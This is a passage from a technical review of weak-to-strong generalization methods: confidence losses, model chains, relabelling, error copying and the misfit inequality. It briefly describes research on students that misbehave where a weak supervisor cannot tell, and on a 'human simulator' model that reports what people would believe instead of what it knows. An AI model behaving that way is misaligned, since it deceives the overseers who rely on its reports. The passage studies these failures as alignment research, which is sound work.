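In *Vision Superalignment*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024) developed the adaptive loss in the table. They objected that the original method requires choosing α by hand and using the same value for every example. Their version calculates the weight separately for each image and is meant to give the student's own answer more influence when the student is confident.

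The formula they printed does something else. Let a be the probability the student gives to its own preferred answer and b the probability it gives to the supervisor's preferred answer. The formula for the weight on the student's answer then simplifies to

β = b / (a + b)

If the two models agree, a and b are the same and β is 0.5. If they disagree, b is smaller than a, so β is below 0.5, and it shrinks as the student becomes more confident, which gives the supervisor more weight. Suppose the student answers "yes" to a yes/no question and the weak label gives "yes" a probability of 0.2. If the student's confidence is 0.7, β is 0.3 and the target is 0.44. If its confidence is 0.9, β is 0.1 and the target is 0.28. The student can still keep its "yes" if training moves in small steps, because β grows as its confidence falls, but in this example its confidence would settle at only about 0.56.

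The formula may be a misprint, and the experiments may have used different code. If the code did follow the formula, the poor results on language tasks are less surprising. The loss would make the student more confident where it agrees with the supervisor but do little to reinforce its answers where they disagree, which is undesirable when the supervisor is as weak as GPT-2.

The adaptive version did slightly better than the original on images. Most of the experiments by Guo and colleagues used ground truth labels as well as the supervisor's, so they do not test weak-to-strong training. Five comparisons on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, used only the supervisor's predictions. In these, the original confidence loss beat plain imitation of the supervisor by about half a percentage point on average, and the adaptive version added another 0.3 points. The largest gain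 over imitation came with a supervisor at 66.9% accuracy, where imitation reached 73.3%, the original loss 74.5% and the adaptive loss 74.7%. In one of the five comparisons, the original loss did slightly worse than imitation.

They also trained a large image model that had learned from unlabeled photographs, which is closer to the setup with language models. Its supervisor classified 80.4% of ImageNet photographs correctly. The student reached 82.3% with plain imitation, 82.4% with the original confidence loss and 82.5% with the adaptive one. The confidence loss made little difference for this kind of model, at least with a supervisor this accurate.

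### A loss that follows the supervisor's confidence

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) contains the most extensive later comparison. Its theory suggests that a student is more likely to surpass its supervisor if the student's predictions are confident, which fits the idea behind the auxiliary loss. Its proposed method, confidence-adaptive cross-entropy (CACE), changes the loss on the 5% to 30% of examples, depending on the setting, where the supervisor is least sure. Unlike the auxiliary loss, CACE does not use the student's own answer as a label.

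On those examples CACE uses reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of student and label:

−p log u − (1 − p) log(1 − u)

For a given weak label, the reverse loss is linear in p, so its minimum is at p = 0 or p = 1. With a weak label of 0.4, the minimum is at p = 0, a confident "no", whereas ordinary cross-entropy has its minimum at p = 0.4. In the long run, the reverse loss therefore pushes the student toward full confidence in whichever answer the supervisor rates more likely. But during a short training run, the reverse loss, like the product loss, barely changes a student that confidently disagrees. For a weak label of 0.4 and a student at 0.9, the gradient on the student's log-odds is about 0.04, compared with 0.5 under ordinary cross-entropy.

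Xu and colleagues compared CACE with naive finetuning and the auxiliary confidence loss. They used GPT-2 and Qwen models for text and paired AlexNet with DINO for ImageNet. The figures below are accuracies in percent, averaged over the model pairings for each text dataset.

| Task | Naive | Confidence loss | CACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, CAI-Harmless (6 pairings) | 95.23 | 95.15 | 95.54 |
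| Preferences, HH-RLHF (6 pairings) | 67.36 | 67.96 | 68.38 |
| Product reviews, Amazon Polarity (3 pairings) | 95.93 | 96.40 | 96.77 |
| ImageNet, smaller DINO student | 61.70 | 61.69 | 61.70 |
| ImageNet, larger DINO student | 66.68 | 68.06 | 70.03 |

CACE beat the confidence loss in 11 of the 12 preference pairings. The confidence loss beat naive finetuning in all six pairings on HH-RLHF but lost to it in five of six on CAI-Harmless. Most of these differences are small. Each preference test set has 4,000 examples, which gives a standard error of about 0.7 points at an accuracy of 67%. Comparing methods on the same examples reduces this error somewhat. The gains were clearest with the larger students. When Qwen-1.8B supervised Qwen-14B on HH-RLHF, accuracy was 66.0% with naive finetuning, 67.7% with the confidence loss and 69.2% with CACE.

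Two experimental details make the comparison less decisive. The reported accuracies for CACE and the confidence loss are the best from several settings, four for CACE and six for the confidence loss, so both are probably higher than someone choosing a setting in advance would get. The description of the confidence loss also differs from the original. As printed, the warm-up applies to the weight on the weak label, so the student first trains only on its own answers and the supervisor's labels are added gradually. Xu and colleagues started with a randomly initialized output layer, so those first answers would have been close to arbitrary. If they ran it this way, they tested a weakened version of the method. If the description is only a notation error, the results on CAI-Harmless are evidence that the loss often fails to help.

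### Tasks without a short list of answers

All of these tests involve classification, where the possible answers form a fixed list. The hardened answer is the student's top choice, which works with any number of categories. But Burns and colleagues consider the balanced threshold practical only when there are few categories, because it needs enough examples of each in a batch.

The confidence loss is harder to apply to written answers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* used it as a baseline for classifying images and text, where it did worse than a method that learns how much weight to give each of several weak supervisors. The paper left the confidence loss out of experiments in which the student had to generate text that people would prefer, because the outputs of the weak and strong models did not correspond in a way the formula could use. Burns and colleagues thought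 their product loss might adapt to generated text more easily, since it does not depend on the other examples in the batch.

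## Bootstrapping and relabelling by the student

Bootstrapping, which uses a chain of models, was the most successful of the original methods on chess puzzles. Reed and colleagues gave the same name to a different method that uses a single model. Using a chain is an old idea in alignment research. People align a model slightly more capable than they are, that model helps align a more capable one, and so on. The hope is that each supervisor can supervise a slightly more capable student, even if it could not supervise a much more capable one.

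### A chain of models

The experimental version replaces the people with a small model:

1. Finetune the smallest model on ground truth and have it label a set of new questions.
2. Finetune a somewhat larger pretrained model on those labels.
3. Have this student label another set of new questions, and finetune a larger model on its answers.
4. Repeat until the largest model has been through training.

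Only the first model learns from ground truth. Each later model starts from its own pretrained weights, so it receives only labels from the model before it.

For chess, Burns and colleagues used three training steps, with two intermediate model sizes between the supervisor and the final student. Each step used 50,000 new puzzles, so a student labelling them had to choose its own moves. If it had labelled the puzzles it had just trained on, it might only have repeated the labels it had memorized.

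Accuracy levelled off under naive finetuning as the student grew larger relative to its supervisor, but it kept rising with the chain, and the largest students gained the most. In preliminary experiments, however, the chain improved results only slightly on the language tasks and not at all in reward modeling.

Burns and colleagues attribute the difference to how PGR changes with the size of the gap. On chess, naive finetuning recovered much of the gap when it was small but little when it was large, so several small steps should beat one big step. On the other two tasks, PGR stayed roughly constant or rose as the gap widened, so that reason for taking small steps doesn't apply.

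The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because a chain would score higher than direct training even if PGR were constant. Suppose a supervisor scores 60% and three models of increasing size have strong ceilings of 70%, 80% and 90%. If every step recovers half of its gap, training the largest model directly gives 75%, while the chain gives 65%, then 72.5%, then about 81%. At a PGR of 10%, which is closer to the reward modeling results, the chain gives 65.6% and direct training gives 63%, a smaller difference that would be easier to miss.

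The chain may have helped so little on the language tasks because an intermediate student makes a worse teacher than its accuracy suggests. The PGRs in the naive experiments came from supervisors trained on ground truth, whereas an intermediate student is trained on another model's labels, including the wrong ones. The mistakes it still makes may be ones that larger models also learn easily. This is a guess, and testing it would require comparing two equally accurate teachers, one trained on ground truth and one on weak labels.

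### Later chains

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, also built a chain for chess puzzles, using open Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The smallest model solved 6.9% of the puzzles. The figures below are the larger students' accuracies in percent.

| Training | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly on the smallest model's labels | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
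| Through the chain | 30.1 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
| On ground truth | 36.2 | 37.0 | 40.0 |

The chain helped at every size, but mostly by a point or less. It helped more when the researchers first filtered each teacher's labels, though the filter needs some true answers. Under direct training, the PGRs come to about 69%, 89% and 94%, rising with the size of the student. This is the opposite of the original chess result, and a small gain from the chain would be expected under Burns and colleagues' explanation.

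The last teacher in this chain was right about five times as often as the original supervisor, yet its labels made the final student only one point more accurate. Under the evaluation used, none of these models solved any puzzles before finetuning. Perhaps the labels mainly taught them to answer in the expected form, which even an inaccurate teacher can demonstrate.

A shorter chain, with one intermediate model, also helped in *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024). It improved the generalization of the final student, the open model Mistral-7B, and lowered its "deception score", which concerns misbehavior on cases the supervisor does not know. The paper suggests that this happens because the intermediate model knows some of those cases, so the final student has fewer chances to misbehave unnoticed. It claims only that adding the intermediate model mitigates the problem "to some extent".

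### How errors travel down a chain

Each student in a chain may depart a little from its teacher, and its departures become labels for the next student. Nothing in a label distinguishes a correction from a new error. In the original chess experiment, each label was a single move, so the next student had no information about its teacher's confidence.

To see what this does over several steps, let a be the teacher's accuracy. Let c be the share of the teacher's mistakes that the student corrects, and n the share of the teacher's right answers that it gets wrong. Then

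student's accuracy = a + c(1 − a) − na

Two example chains both start from a supervisor with 70% accuracy. In the first, every student corrects 40% of its teacher's mistakes and gets wrong 10% of the questions its teacher answered correctly. In the second, the rates are 30% and 20%. All figures in the table are percentages of the whole set of questions.

| Step | First chain: corrections | New errors | Accuracy | Second chain: corrections | New errors | Accuracy |
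|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | | | 70.00 | | | 70.00 |
| 1 | 12.00 | 7.00 | 75.00 | 9.00 | 14.00 | 65.00 |
| 2 | 10.00 | 7.50 | 77.50 | 10.50 | 13.00 | 62.50 |
| 3 | 9.00 | 7.75 | 78.75 | 11.25 | 12.50 | 61.25 |

The second chain's accuracy falls even though its students are more likely to correct a mistake than to spoil a right answer, because a teacher at 70% accuracy has more right answers to spoil than mistakes to correct. Accuracy rises only while a is below c/(c + n), which is 80% for the first chain and 60% for the second, and each chain moves towards that limit. The first chain's students, which improved on a 70% supervisor, would therefore lower accuracy if they started from a 90% one. Their first step would correct 4% of the answers and spoil 9%, leaving 85% correct.

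The final student also ends up further from the original supervisor. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and a student's chance of being right depends only on whether its teacher was right. In the first chain, the first student disagrees with the supervisor on 19% of questions and the third on about 33%, but each is right on 63% of the questions where it disagrees. The third student is more accurate because it disagrees with the supervisor more often. A person deciding whether to trust the student on a particular disagreement is therefore no better off than after the first step.

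These rates will not stay constant in real chains. The students get larger, which should help them correct more errors and introduce fewer. But they probably correct the easy mistakes first, which leaves harder ones for later students. Accuracy figures alone cannot separate these effects. Accuracy rose at every step of the Qwen3 chain, so each student must have corrected more errors than it introduced, but some new errors could still have been passed on to the last student.

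### Letting the student rewrite the labels

A different approach changes the labels before any training on them. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, call it refinement. Their main version works as follows:

1. A weak model answers a set of questions in the desired way, with mistakes.
2. Some of these questions and answers go into the strong model's prompt as examples.
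3. The strong model, not yet finetuned, answers the remaining questions after reading the examples.
4. Those new answers replace the weak labels, and the strong model is finetuned on them.

One experiment was meant to teach a model to talk like a pirate. The weak model, Falcon-7B, answered in a pirate voice that John Wayne played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. GPT-3.5, given other pirate answers in its prompt, kept the voice but correctly named Paul Newman.

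The strong model is not given the weak answer to the question it is relabelling, so its own answer always replaces the weak one. This resembles the confidence loss with all the weight on the student's answer, except that the weak examples in the prompt still influence that answer. If the weak model was right about a fact that the strong model gets wrong, relabelling would replace the correct answer with an incorrect one. The method therefore assumes that the supervisor is needed to show what kind of answer people want, and that the student can get the content right itself.

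### The case against training on weak answers

Somerstep and colleagues argue that plain finetuning cannot separate these two things. In their model, finetuning fits the weak labels while a penalty of strength η holds the student near its original state. On average, the result is a weighted mixture:

finetuned student = (1/(1 + η)) × weak model + (η/(1 + η)) × original strong model

In the pirate task, the weak model has the right voice but gets facts wrong, while the original strong model gets the facts right in the wrong voice. A mixture of the two has some of both faults. Changing η shifts the balance between these faults, but adding more weak labels does not remove the remaining error.

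The argument does not rule out a student that beats its supervisor, since a mixture can be closer to the target than either part. It also assumes that finetuning blends two fixed sets of answers. A real model might learn the voice faster than the false facts, and the gains from naive finetuning on language tasks suggest that something like this can happen.

For refinement, they prove a more favorable result. They treat the strong model as a mixture of "concepts", for example different personas, one of which is the target. As examples from the weak model accumulate in the prompt, the weight on the wrong concepts shrinks exponentially, though more slowly if the weak model is worse. But the proof requires that the strong model already contains the target concept and that the weak model's mistakes do not point to another concept. It also assumes that the strong model treats the examples as independent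 pieces of evidence, which they admit is a strong assumption.

### Results of relabelling

The persona experiment also tested a chain from the weak model through GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o-mini. The researchers could not change the loss function for OpenAI's models, so they approximated the confidence loss by giving each training question two answers, one from the weak model and one from the strong model. GPT-4o graded the final student's answers from 1 to 10 for content and for style, on small versions of two question sets. The averages below cover four weak supervisors.

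| Method | TruthfulQA content | TruthfulQA style | AlpacaEval content | AlpacaEval style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement | 7.3 | 7.3 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Chain | 3.8 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| Two answers per question | 6.9 | 3.8 | 8.1 | 2.8 |

The chain passed on the style along with much of the weak models' inaccuracy. This is the closest these experiments come to showing harm from a chain, but it doesn't show that errors grew from one step to the next. Somerstep and colleagues say the intermediate model gave some protection compared with training directly on the weak answers, and the comparison gives scores only for the final student. Training on both answers protected the content but taught much less of the style. Refinement best balanced content and style, though each question set had only 100 questions and another language model graded the answers.

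They also tested mathematical word problems, where wrong answers are easier to identify. Plain finetuning on weak solutions often left GPT-3.5 worse at these problems than before, while refinement improved it. For GPT-4o-mini, refinement beat plain finetuning but improved little on the original model, as one might expect when most of the training signal comes from the model's own answers.

That comparison with the original model is stricter than PGR. Somerstep and colleagues argue that weak-to-strong training succeeds only if the student outperforms the same strong model without weak supervision. Some of the naively trained chess students would fail that test. Anyone proposing to use these methods should want their students to pass it too.

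### When the student misreads the supervisor

Showing the strong model weak examples can backfire if it infers the wrong lesson from them. Somerstep and colleagues, for example, wanted a model to write about women more often in stories about male-dominated jobs. Their training set contained short biographies of 52 famous women, into which GPT-4o had inserted factual errors, such as calling the astronomer Vera Rubin a botanist. When they asked the strong model to infer the values behind these texts, it picked up harmful attitudes towards women from the false accounts of their achievements.

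They switched to a simpler procedure that gives the strong model one question and its weak answer, and asks it to improve the answer. Before training, 71% of GPT-3.5's stories were about women. Plain finetuning on the faulty biographies raised this to 100% but lowered the model's factual accuracy score from 8.97 to 7.80 out of 10. Finetuning on the improved biographies gave 96% and 9.03. The test suited the method because the errors were deliberate changes to facts about well-known people, and the strong model could be expected to recognize them.

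Even without such a misreading, relabelling may teach the desired behavior only partly. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) analyzed a more general version of the concept model in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*. They showed that the relabelled answers generally keep some influence from the wrong concepts, which leaves an error that more training data does not remove. In another persona test, refinement preserved accuracy but did not fully transfer the persona. A third method preserved accuracy and transferred the persona by sorting the strong model's answers into clusters and finetuning on the cluster most like the weak answers. However, the paper describes the general procedure as idealized and possibly impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning, where the right answers may not form a cluster identifiable by style.

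The student can also relabel only part of the data. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* uses the student's labels only on questions that a trained classifier predicts the student can answer. For the rest, it keeps the weak labels but adjusts them so that similar questions receive similar labels. New errors enter the training set when the classifier wrongly predicts that the student can answer a question.

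## Which supervisor errors the student copies

Keeping the student's own answers, through the confidence loss or relabelling, can correct the supervisor's mistakes only if the student has not already learned them. To see how often the student copies these mistakes, Burns and colleagues measured how often the two models agreed on test questions, first overall and then separately for the questions the supervisor got right and the ones it got wrong.

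### Agreement on right and wrong labels

On a two-answer task, every disagreement in the first group is a new error, and every agreement in the second is a copied error.

Naively finetuned students often agreed with their supervisors on all three tasks and at every model size. The agreement rate was often higher than the supervisors' accuracy, which is a sign that the students copied their supervisors' errors.

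Agreement with the supervisor fell as students got larger, especially on the supervisor's mistakes. This surprised Burns and colleagues, since a larger model has more capacity to fit whatever labels it gets. Early stopping does not explain the trend, because agreement also fell with size in the chess and reward modeling runs, which did not use it. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited finetuning data. Earlier work on distillation had found that networks trained to reproduce another network's outputs are surprisingly bad at it.

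A simpler explanation is that larger students know more of the answers. On a yes/no task, a student that agrees with a supervisor's mistake is also wrong, so its rate of agreement on those mistakes is just its error rate on those questions. A larger model that knows more will have a lower rate even if it is no worse at imitation. The agreement counts can't show whether larger students imitate less or know more.

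Lower agreement with the supervisor does not always mean higher accuracy. As students grew, their agreement with supervisors on chess fell, but with the smallest supervisors their accuracy stayed roughly flat. Most of the additional disagreements in those cases must have been useless, with students making new errors that cancelled out their corrections or replacing one wrong move with another.

The confidence loss lowered agreement mainly on the supervisor's mistakes, and in a handful of the settings where it worked best, total agreement even fell below the student's own accuracy. Both quantities include the questions that both models get right, so subtracting one from the other leaves

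student's accuracy − agreement = corrections − copied errors

A student in that position has corrected more of its supervisor's mistakes than it has copied. The invented figures below illustrate this for a supervisor that answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly.

| Out of 100 questions | Naive | Confidence loss |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right, student agrees | 57 | 56 |
| Supervisor right, student wrong (new errors) | 3 | 4 |
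| Supervisor wrong, student right (corrections) | 11 | 28 |
| Supervisor wrong, student agrees (copied errors) | 29 | 12 |
| Total agreement | 86 | 68 |
| Student's accuracy | 68 | 84 |

The student can also make new errors on questions the supervisor got right (the second row). Burns and colleagues plot the student's agreement with the supervisor on these questions, and any shortfall from 100% consists of new errors. They don't give a rate for these errors, but they say the loss worked "primarily" on the supervisor's mistakes, so it may also have caused some errors where the supervisor was right. Even a low rate would matter. If the supervisor is 70% accurate and the student gets 5% of those correctly labeled questions wrong, the student loses 3.5 points and has to correct almost 12% of the supervisor's mistakes to break even.

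### Overfitting within a single pass

A strong student can get worse by overfitting to its supervisor's errors before it has seen any training example twice. It learns a pattern in the mistakes, and because the pattern also holds for new questions, it makes the same mistakes on them. In the usual kind of overfitting, a model memorizes its training examples and gets worse on new ones, typically after several passes over the data.

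Burns and colleagues saw students start to learn their supervisors' errors partway through training. This was clearest in reward modeling, where they trained for a single pass through the data. When supervisor and student were close in size, the student's accuracy typically rose throughout. When the gap was large, it often rose at first and then started to fall well before the pass ended. The researchers saw the same effect in language tasks. On three of them, they tracked how often the student agreed with the supervisor's right labels and with its wrong ones as training went on. The student often generalized well at first and then learned the supervisor's errors. The confidence loss reduced this later learning of errors.

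To estimate how much accuracy is lost this way, they scored students against ground truth throughout training and took the best score. The table gives the gain in PGR. In some comparisons the baseline is the student at the end of training, and in others it is a student stopped where it best matched a held-out set of weak labels.

| Task and training | Baseline | Gain in PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Reward modeling, naive | End of training | about 5 points |
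| Language tasks, naive | End of training | 15 points |
| Language tasks, naive | Stopped by weak labels | 10 points |
| Language tasks, naive, large gaps only | Stopped by weak labels | 15 points |
| Language tasks, confidence loss, large gaps only | Stopped by weak labels | about 5 points |

A gain of five points is substantial for reward modeling, where naive students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Together with the additional finetuning on unlabeled conversations, stopping at the best point brought PGR to between 30% and 40%, which is competitive with the other two tasks. For the language tasks, the last two rows are the most informative. Stopping at the best point helped much less when students were trained with the confidence loss, which suggests that they had learned fewer of the supervisor's errors by the end of training.

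Nobody could use this stopping rule in practice, because it requires the true answers to the questions, and an overseer who had enough of them could train on them directly. Choosing the best of many noisy scores also slightly inflates the result, as Burns and colleagues acknowledge.

Deciding when to stop training by checking the student against held-out weak labels requires no true answers, and the main language experiments used this method. Judging by the table, though, it captured only about a third of the possible gain. The held-out labels contain the same systematic mistakes as the training labels, so a student that has just learned one of those mistakes will match the held-out labels better than before, and training will continue while true accuracy falls. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also concludes, from theory and experiments, that the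 strong model should avoid excessive training, but the overseer must still decide how much is excessive.

### Errors a student can reproduce

A student can overfit in this way only if its supervisor's mistakes follow a pattern it can learn. Burns and colleagues tested this with a simple experiment in which they controlled what the student could imitate. They ran science questions from SciQ through a medium-sized model, recorded its activations, and trained linear classifiers on them to serve as supervisors and students. Each supervisor received only the first 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 features of the activations, while the student received all of them. The student could therefore reproduce any supervisor perfectly by giving the other features zero weight. The supervisors were trained on 10,000 examples with true labels and then gave hard labels to 13,000 others. Their accuracy ranged from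 57.6% with 10 features to 84.5% with 1,000.

Students trained on these labels hardly improved on their supervisors. They agreed with their supervisors far more often than the supervisors were correct, but still less than 100% of the time, probably because the data was finite and the training included a light penalty on large weights.

Next, the researchers flipped true labels at random until their error rate matched each supervisor's. The students trained on these labels now did substantially better than the labels themselves.

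The last version combined the two kinds of error. The labels came from the supervisor with 300 features, which was 80.3% accurate, and the researchers flipped up to a tenth of them at random. Flipping a tenth lowers the labels' accuracy to about 74%. The students still reached roughly 80% accuracy, so they corrected the random errors but copied the supervisor's own mistakes.

In their main experiments, Burns and colleagues added random noise to real weak labels, in effect making the supervisor harder to imitate. The students reproduced the labels less well, especially early in training, but were no more accurate in the end. This may be because the students average away the added noise, which leaves the supervisor's systematic errors in place.

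### A habit and a coin flip

Suppose a supervisor labels 10,000 yes/no questions and gets 2,000 wrong. In one case, it misreads negation and its mistakes are exactly the 2,000 questions containing "not". In the other case, its 2,000 mistakes fall on questions at random.

If a supervisor answers correctly except that it reverses its answer whenever a question contains "not", a student that learns the same rule can match all 10,000 of its labels. Answering every question correctly would match only 8,000. Training therefore favors the supervisor's rule, and a student that learns it will be 80% accurate on new questions, just like its supervisor.

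If the supervisor's mistakes are random, the student can't tell from a question whether its label is wrong. It minimizes its loss by giving the correct answer a probability of 0.8, because 80% of the labels are correct. The answer it rates most likely is then always correct, so it could reach 100% accuracy if it had enough data and could do the task. If 1,000 of the 2,000 mistakes in 10,000 labels instead come from a supervisor habit that the student can learn, the student averages away only the random mistakes and ends up at 90% accuracy.

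A student can pick up a supervisor's habit and make more mistakes from it than the supervisor does. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 questions are negated, and the supervisor gets 60% of those wrong and everything else right. It makes 1,200 mistakes, for an accuracy of 88%. A student that cannot tell which negated questions are labeled correctly learns to prefer the reversed answer on all 2,000, because most of their labels are reversed. Its accuracy is 80%. The supervisor answered 800 of those questions correctly, so the student's mistakes on them are new, but they still come from the supervisor's habit. A new error is therefore not always evidence that the student was following its own judgment.

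These examples leave out what the student knows from pretraining. A student that already understands negation can easily answer correctly, which fits most of the labels from the start, but it needs many examples to learn the exception. That would produce the rise and fall in accuracy during training. One pass through 2,000 negated questions may be plenty to learn the exception.

### Supervisors with equal accuracy

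Burns and colleagues then varied the kind of error on three of the language tasks while keeping the labels exactly as accurate as the real weak supervisor's. Starting from the true answers, they flipped labels in one of five ways:

- at random
- on the longest prompts
- on the shortest prompts
- where the strong ceiling model was least confident
- where the strong ceiling model was most confidently correct

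PGR varied widely between these sets of labels. When the errors were on the longest prompts, students overfitted much faster than to a real supervisor, presumably because length is easy to detect. With random errors, accuracy often kept improving throughout training. The confidence loss could help even when the errors were easy to imitate.

A supervisor's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what its student will learn. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives a small mathematical example in which the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in both cases, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending only on whether the student can represent the largest error. The paper also cites work by Goel and colleagues as evidence that the gains of real language models depend on how well supervisor and student complement each other, as well as on the supervisor's accuracy.

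### The human simulator

People's mistakes are probably systematic. Many people share the same misconceptions, find the same confident prose persuasive, and overlook the same kinds of bug. A language model trained on human writing may already have learned patterns that let it reproduce these mistakes.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarizes a distinction that Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu drew in their work on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows when people can't fully check its outputs. A model trained on human labels might learn to be a "direct translator", which faithfully reports what the model internally represents, or a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would conclude from limited evidence.

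A translator with the right answer and a simulator say the same thing on any question that people judge correctly. Human labels can only tell them apart where people are wrong, and there the simulator fits the labels better. If people make 300 mistakes in 10,000 labels, a perfectly informed translator contradicts 300 labels and the simulator contradicts none. More careful labelling reduces the 300 but never makes the translator fit better than the simulator. With no mistakes, the two would fit the labels equally well, but they could still behave differently on questions too hard for people to judge.

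The hope is that translation is easier for the model to learn than imitating its supervisor. The original experiments are mild evidence for this, since the students did not copy all of their supervisors' errors. But small language models are probably harder to imitate than people. When Burns and colleagues put the supervisor's verdict in every prompt, the confidence loss did only a little better than naive finetuning. Its average PGR was 0.046, compared with around 0.8 on the unmodified tasks. The loss helped noticeably on several tasks, but in most cases the students still generalized poorly, presumably because they had few disagreements left for it to preserve.

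Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones when the supervisor was a small model, but this trend might reverse with human supervisors, because larger models are probably better at predicting people. In that case, standard ways of restraining the student's fit to its labels may be worth trying again. Burns and colleagues found no benefit from them in 2023, but note that such restraint could matter more where the student can fit the weak labels well.

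People also make unsystematic errors when they are tired or hurried, and different annotators make different mistakes, so a student should be able to average some of these errors away. *REALM* (2026) warns that ordinary finetuning ignores who wrote each label, so the model learns the errors of less expert annotators. The synthetic experiment suggests that this danger is greatest when the less expert annotators tend to make the same mistakes.

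### Tests with human labels and known biases

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) compared human labels with labels that a model generated for itself by searching for a set it found mutually predictable and logically consistent. For judging which of two chatbot responses was more helpful and harmless, training on crowdsourced labels gave substantially lower accuracy than training on the model's own. Each training label came from one annotator, and the test answers were majority votes of four human labels, so any mistake that most people make would have counted as correct. The result therefore doesn't show that the model copied a shared human bias.

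The second task had an objective answer. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the model had to say which was more likely to be the man's. Five human annotators averaged 60% on test examples. The model reached 80% when prompted with either true labels or its own, but scored lower when prompted with human labels. The weaker supervisor held the model back here, but the human labels were only 53.8% accurate, barely better than chance, so they may have contained too little information about the task. The experiment also prompted the model with only 48 labelled examples, which gives a student much less opportunity to learn its supervisor's habits than a full finetuning run would.

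*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods on data with a deliberate distraction. Most methods picked up the political leaning of statements even when the prompt asked about their factual accuracy, which was unrelated to leaning. On mathematics problems, performance fell when the prompt said that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. The methods used either no labels or only labels from an easier task, so the results don't directly test whether a student copies a weak supervisor. They do show that a pretrained model may pick out another feature more easily than the truth. If human raters tended to call statements from their own political side accurate, a student could reproduce their errors by learning to recognize political leaning.

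*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies weak supervisors and unlabeled data that both carry systematic biases, such as correlations with demographic factors. It proposes retraining the student, after the usual weak-to-strong training, on the examples where the student is most confident. Like the confidence loss, this works only if the student is more confident when it is right. A student that has thoroughly learned the supervisor's bias may be most confident on the examples where the bias applies.

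Burns and colleagues suggested a more direct test, in which eight- or nine-year-old schoolchildren supervise a strong model. In the later version of their paper, they propose using people who label questions outside their expertise. If experts knew the true answers, researchers could measure separately how often the student agrees with correct and incorrect human labels, as in the original experiments, and see whether larger models copy fewer human errors or more.

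## Theorems that turn disagreement into improvement

Labels and predictions alone cannot show whether a student's disagreements are corrections or new errors. But theorists have proved that, under certain assumptions, a student that disagrees with its supervisor must be the better of the two. These assumptions supply information that would otherwise come from the missing true answers, so an overseer would need some way to check that the assumptions hold.

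### The misfit inequality

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied regression, where the answer to each question is a number, such as the solubility of a molecule. A model's error is its average squared difference from the true numbers. The misfit is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the supervisor's. Under their assumptions,

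student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

If the supervisor's error is 25 and the misfit is 16, the student's error is at most 9. The result is attractive because measuring the misfit doesn't require true answers.

In their setup, the pretrained part of the student stays fixed and turns each question into a list of features. Finetuning adjusts only a final layer that combines those features. The student's class is the set of all functions it could reach this way. The theorem needs four assumptions:

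- **Squared loss.** Training minimizes the squared difference from the weak labels.
- **Full optimization.** Training finds the function in the class with the smallest misfit over all possible questions, not just over a sample.
- **Convexity.** A weighted average of two functions in the class is also in the class. This is true of a linear final layer.
- **Realizability.** The class contains the truth, so some setting of the final layer answers every question correctly.

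The supervisor can be any function at all.

The proof is geometric. Treat each function as a point whose coordinates are its answers to all the questions, so that average squared differences become squared distances. Call the supervisor W, the student S and the truth T. Training makes S the point in the class closest to W, known as the projection of W onto the class. Since S and T are both in the class and the class is convex, the straight line between them is in it too. A small step t along that line leads to S + t(T − S), whose squared distance from W is

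|W − S|² − 2t(W − S)·(T − S) + t²|T − S|²

This cannot be less than |W − S|², because S is already the closest point. So 2(W − S)·(T − S) is at most t|T − S|² however small t is, which means that (W − S)·(T − S) cannot be positive. In other words, the angle at S between the supervisor and the truth is at least 90 degrees. Now expand the supervisor's error:

|W − T|² = |W − S|² + |S − T|² − 2(W − S)·(T − S)

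The last term is never negative, so the supervisor's error is at least the misfit plus the student's error. If the final layer is linear and its weights are unrestricted, the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the student's gain equals the misfit.

### The same misfit with different truths

An example in the plane shows that realizability is the most important assumption. If the student's class is the horizontal axis and the supervisor is at (3, 4), training puts the student at (3, 0), the closest point on the axis. The misfit is 4² = 16.

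| Truth | Supervisor's squared error | Student's squared error | Student's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 25 | 9 | 16 |
| (0, 1) | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| (0, 2) | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| (3, 4) | 0 | 16 | −16 |

In the first row, the truth is on the axis, so the theorem applies and the gain equals the misfit. In the last row, the supervisor is right about everything, so wherever the student differs from it, the student is wrong. An overseer would see the same supervisor, the same student and a misfit of 16 in all four rows.

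If the truth is at height b, the gain is 16 − 8b, so the student improves only when b is below 2. The projection argument gives a similar condition for any convex class. Let ε be the smallest squared error that any function in the class can reach, which corresponds to the strong ceiling. Then the gain is at least

misfit − 2√(misfit × ε)

The student therefore improves whenever ε is less than a quarter of the misfit. Charikar and colleagues prove a second theorem of this kind, in which one error term grows with √ε and others shrink as the number of weak labels grows. But measuring ε requires ground truth. Assuming that ε is small means assuming that the student could do the task well. An overseer may have good reason to believe this but cannot confirm it from the misfit.

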